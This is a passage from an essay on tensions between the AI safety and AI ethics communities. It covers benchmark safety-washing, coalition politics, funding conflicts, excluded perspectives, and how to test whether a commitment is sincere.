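A company can therefore raise its scores on the first three tests by training a larger model. Most of the bias tests don't have this weakness, but one of them, BBQ, shows how borrowing from ethics research can go wrong. Some of its questions are ambiguous, such as which of two job applicants is bad with computers when the text gives only their ages, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ also includes a comparison set in which the text gives the answer, so those questions mostly test reading. Results on the comparison set had a 77% correlation with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented them as a measure of safety. The models in the study are now old and the figures may have changed, but this is better evidence of borrowed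 legitimacy than any analysis of wording.

It also partly answers the argument, because several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the 2023 statement on extinction. People worried about catastrophe have made similar complaints elsewhere. One commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, wrote that safety teams at the leading companies had made the community far too complacent. So the argument is much stronger against companies than against safety researchers in general, some of whom have accused the companies of the same thing.

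The fields also disagree about who changed the meaning of "AI safety". In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported Nelson's view that the term had always covered a wide range of harms until the British government tried to narrow it. Yudkowsky guessed instead that researchers who study bias were broadening the term to stop work on preventing extinction.

### Would a broad agenda weaken work on the gravest risks?

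Yudkowsky's suspicion is part of an argument that mirrors the one about distraction. According to this argument, preventing the worst disasters requires specific and often unpopular measures, but a broad alliance brings in causes that are more popular or easier to explain. If politicians can satisfy the alliance by dealing with those causes, they may never get to the worst risks.

Yudkowsky wants separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair because he thinks they are different problems. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Albergotti that people should name the danger they mean, such as deepfakes. Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee on AI feared that conservatives would see all AI safety as "woke AI" and might then oppose work on biological weapons risks too.

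Leicht developed the argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. He expected that a mass movement would have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, since complicated arguments about losing control of AI don't draw large crowds to protests. But useful safety policies change quickly, and a movement that had campaigned for a pause at GPT-4's level would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths fall, but a reduction in extinction risk isn't visible. Leicht therefore thought the more popular causes would gradually take over the movement. He preferred small groups with narrow aims, such as a youth organization that campaigns against sexual images of children.

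The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* compares an AI safety advocate who comments on everything to an astronomer who discovers an approaching asteroid and then keeps posting about zoning. It criticizes comments on unrelated politics such as housing and immigration, not on AI ethics. In the comments section, one reader called the AI safety community's reluctance to join the political left, which pays more attention to present harms, one of its biggest missed opportunities.

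Supporters of a broad alliance think safety advocates have little choice but to join one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that organized groups will shape whatever Congress passes, and that safety advocates who stay out of politics will have their concerns left out. The forum post *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that people need to take broadly the same actions against both kinds of harm.

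A small share of a large movement's time may also contribute more than all of a small movement's time. If 1,000 activists work only on loss of control, a coalition of 50,000 that spends 5% of its time on the subject still does more, the equivalent of 2,500 people working on it full-time. Leicht would reply that the coalition may ask for the wrong thing.

So far, legislation shows little sign of dilution. A very broad coalition defended the states' right to regulate AI in 2025, but state laws on frontier AI still focus on catastrophes and mostly leave out discrimination and jobs. Ethics researchers therefore seem to have more reason than safety researchers to fear that an alliance will neglect their concerns, at least in American state legislatures. This could change if the alliance became a mass movement of the kind Leicht describes.

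### Who pays the experts, and who is missing?

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they form their views independently and some of them know the harm firsthand. Many AI researchers work for the companies they study, receive money from them or may want a job there later. Most of the experts in the surveys also live in rich countries. Their agreement could therefore reflect shared interests or a shared background.

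The 2023 exchange shows that each side has some grounds for this charge against the other. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and the DAIR statement called academics in the AI boom "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Some safety researchers are uneasy too. Daniel Filan, quoted in Transformer, said it would seem suspicious if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. But nobody seems to have measured how much funding affects which risks researchers rank highly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding, lobbying and geopolitics out of their study, even though they think these may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields.

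A conflict of interest suggests that a claim needs closer inspection, though the claim may still be true. A company that wants to avoid regulation has an incentive to endorse more research and voluntary principles, and to oppose liability. Its support for a long list of research topics should therefore count for less than support for a law that could cost it money.

A harder objection to dismiss is that most of the Delphi panel came from Europe or North America. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither warnings of apocalypse nor the usual focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to poorer countries, and cites the misinformation that disrupted Kenya even before large language models. On this view, bringing ethics and safety researchers together would not be enough, because both groups may overlook people in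 those countries.

Governments outside Europe and North America take part in some of the agreements. Chinese scientists helped found the dialogues on extreme risks, and in October 2026, 163 states supported negotiations on autonomous weapons while the United States voted against. The vote is good evidence that concern about these weapons isn't limited to rich countries. But diplomats don't necessarily speak for migrants under surveillance or for the Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI. The DAIR statement asked for people like these to have a say, but none of the expert surveys included them, so this criticism has the weakest reply of the five.

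### Is a strategic alliance worse for being strategic?

Some advocates are open about their strategy. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". By that he meant working with people who are worried about their children or about data centres.

Someone who benefits from a law may not care why others voted for it. If a safety group, in return for a favour, helps pass a rule that lets rejected job applicants appeal to a person, an applicant who wins her appeal is no worse off because of the group's motive. Ordinary politics depends on such trades. But a strategic agreement differs from an incompletely theorized one, in which everybody wants the measure itself for their own reasons. A partner who wants only the favour has no reason to defend the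 rule after receiving it.

This matters most once a law is in force. Suppose a new agency can afford ten investigators. A safety group that never cared about hiring software may argue for assigning all ten to biological weapons. If it succeeds, nobody will enforce the hiring rules its former allies wanted. Those allies could reduce this risk by writing a minimum share of the budget for hiring enforcement into the law, but only if they realize that the safety group's support is conditional.

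Hiding a strategic alliance is therefore a bigger problem than forming one. Leicht warns that politicians who learn that safety funders have engineered a popular movement may also dismiss people who held the same views all along. If the members of an alliance say openly what each wants, they avoid this risk and can bargain over the details. A superficial agreement makes bargaining harder, because the members don't know there is anything to bargain over.

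Even an open alliance may be hard to form. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that little connects striking Hollywood writers, residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence. One suggestion in the article is that the groups meet regularly until they find a common aim, but many people doubt they would.

### What would sincere agreement look like?

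Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, ask how outsiders can tell a real commitment to AI ethics from a symbolic one. A company's willingness to pay for a commitment is useful evidence. Suppose half of all AI companies are sincere about a shared goal. If 90% of the sincere companies and 80% of the others would sign a general statement, a signature raises the chance that a company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of the sincere companies and 10% of the others would accept an expensive audit, accepting one raises that chance from 50% to 86%.

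The same reasoning applies to research groups, funders and campaigners in every field.

| What to watch | Weak evidence of sincerity | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A safety funder announces a grant for ethics | Ethics receives a larger share of a fixed budget, and its researchers choose the questions |
| Co-authorship | Two fields write a paper for a joint conference | The same people keep working together after the joint grant ends, and publish results that embarrass one side |
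| Positions | A group signs a broad declaration | It rejects a deal that meets its own demands and drops its ally's |
| Company tests | A new model scores better on tests that reward general ability | The company reports poor results on tests that a larger model doesn't automatically pass |

A funder can spend more on bias research without giving it higher priority. If that spending rises from $2 million to $4 million while the funder's total budget grows from $100 million to $200 million, the share is still 2%. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship network provides a baseline for later comparison, but a rise in joint papers would be weak evidence of closer collaboration if researchers were only adding names to satisfy a conference rule.

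Coalition members' positions on legislation may be the best test of their agreement, because legislators regularly try to divide coalitions by offering one member what it wants. The 2025 compromise on state AI laws offered Senator Marsha Blackburn roughly what she wanted, and she accepted it before withdrawing her support. Her withdrawal helped her allies, but she may have withdrawn because she decided the exceptions she had won were too weak.

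Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was costlier. The company lost federal business because it insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which also concern ethics researchers. The net cost is uncertain because the company may have gained goodwill among customers and employees, but few companies would give up federal business for publicity.

The tests should apply to ethics researchers as well. These researchers could show that they take catastrophic risks seriously by supporting DNA-order screening in a bill that does nothing about discrimination, or by lending a well-known auditor to a team that studies loss of control. Any group could also publish, before negotiations begin, a list of its allies' demands that it will not trade away. Outsiders could then check whether the group keeps to the list when someone offers it a deal.
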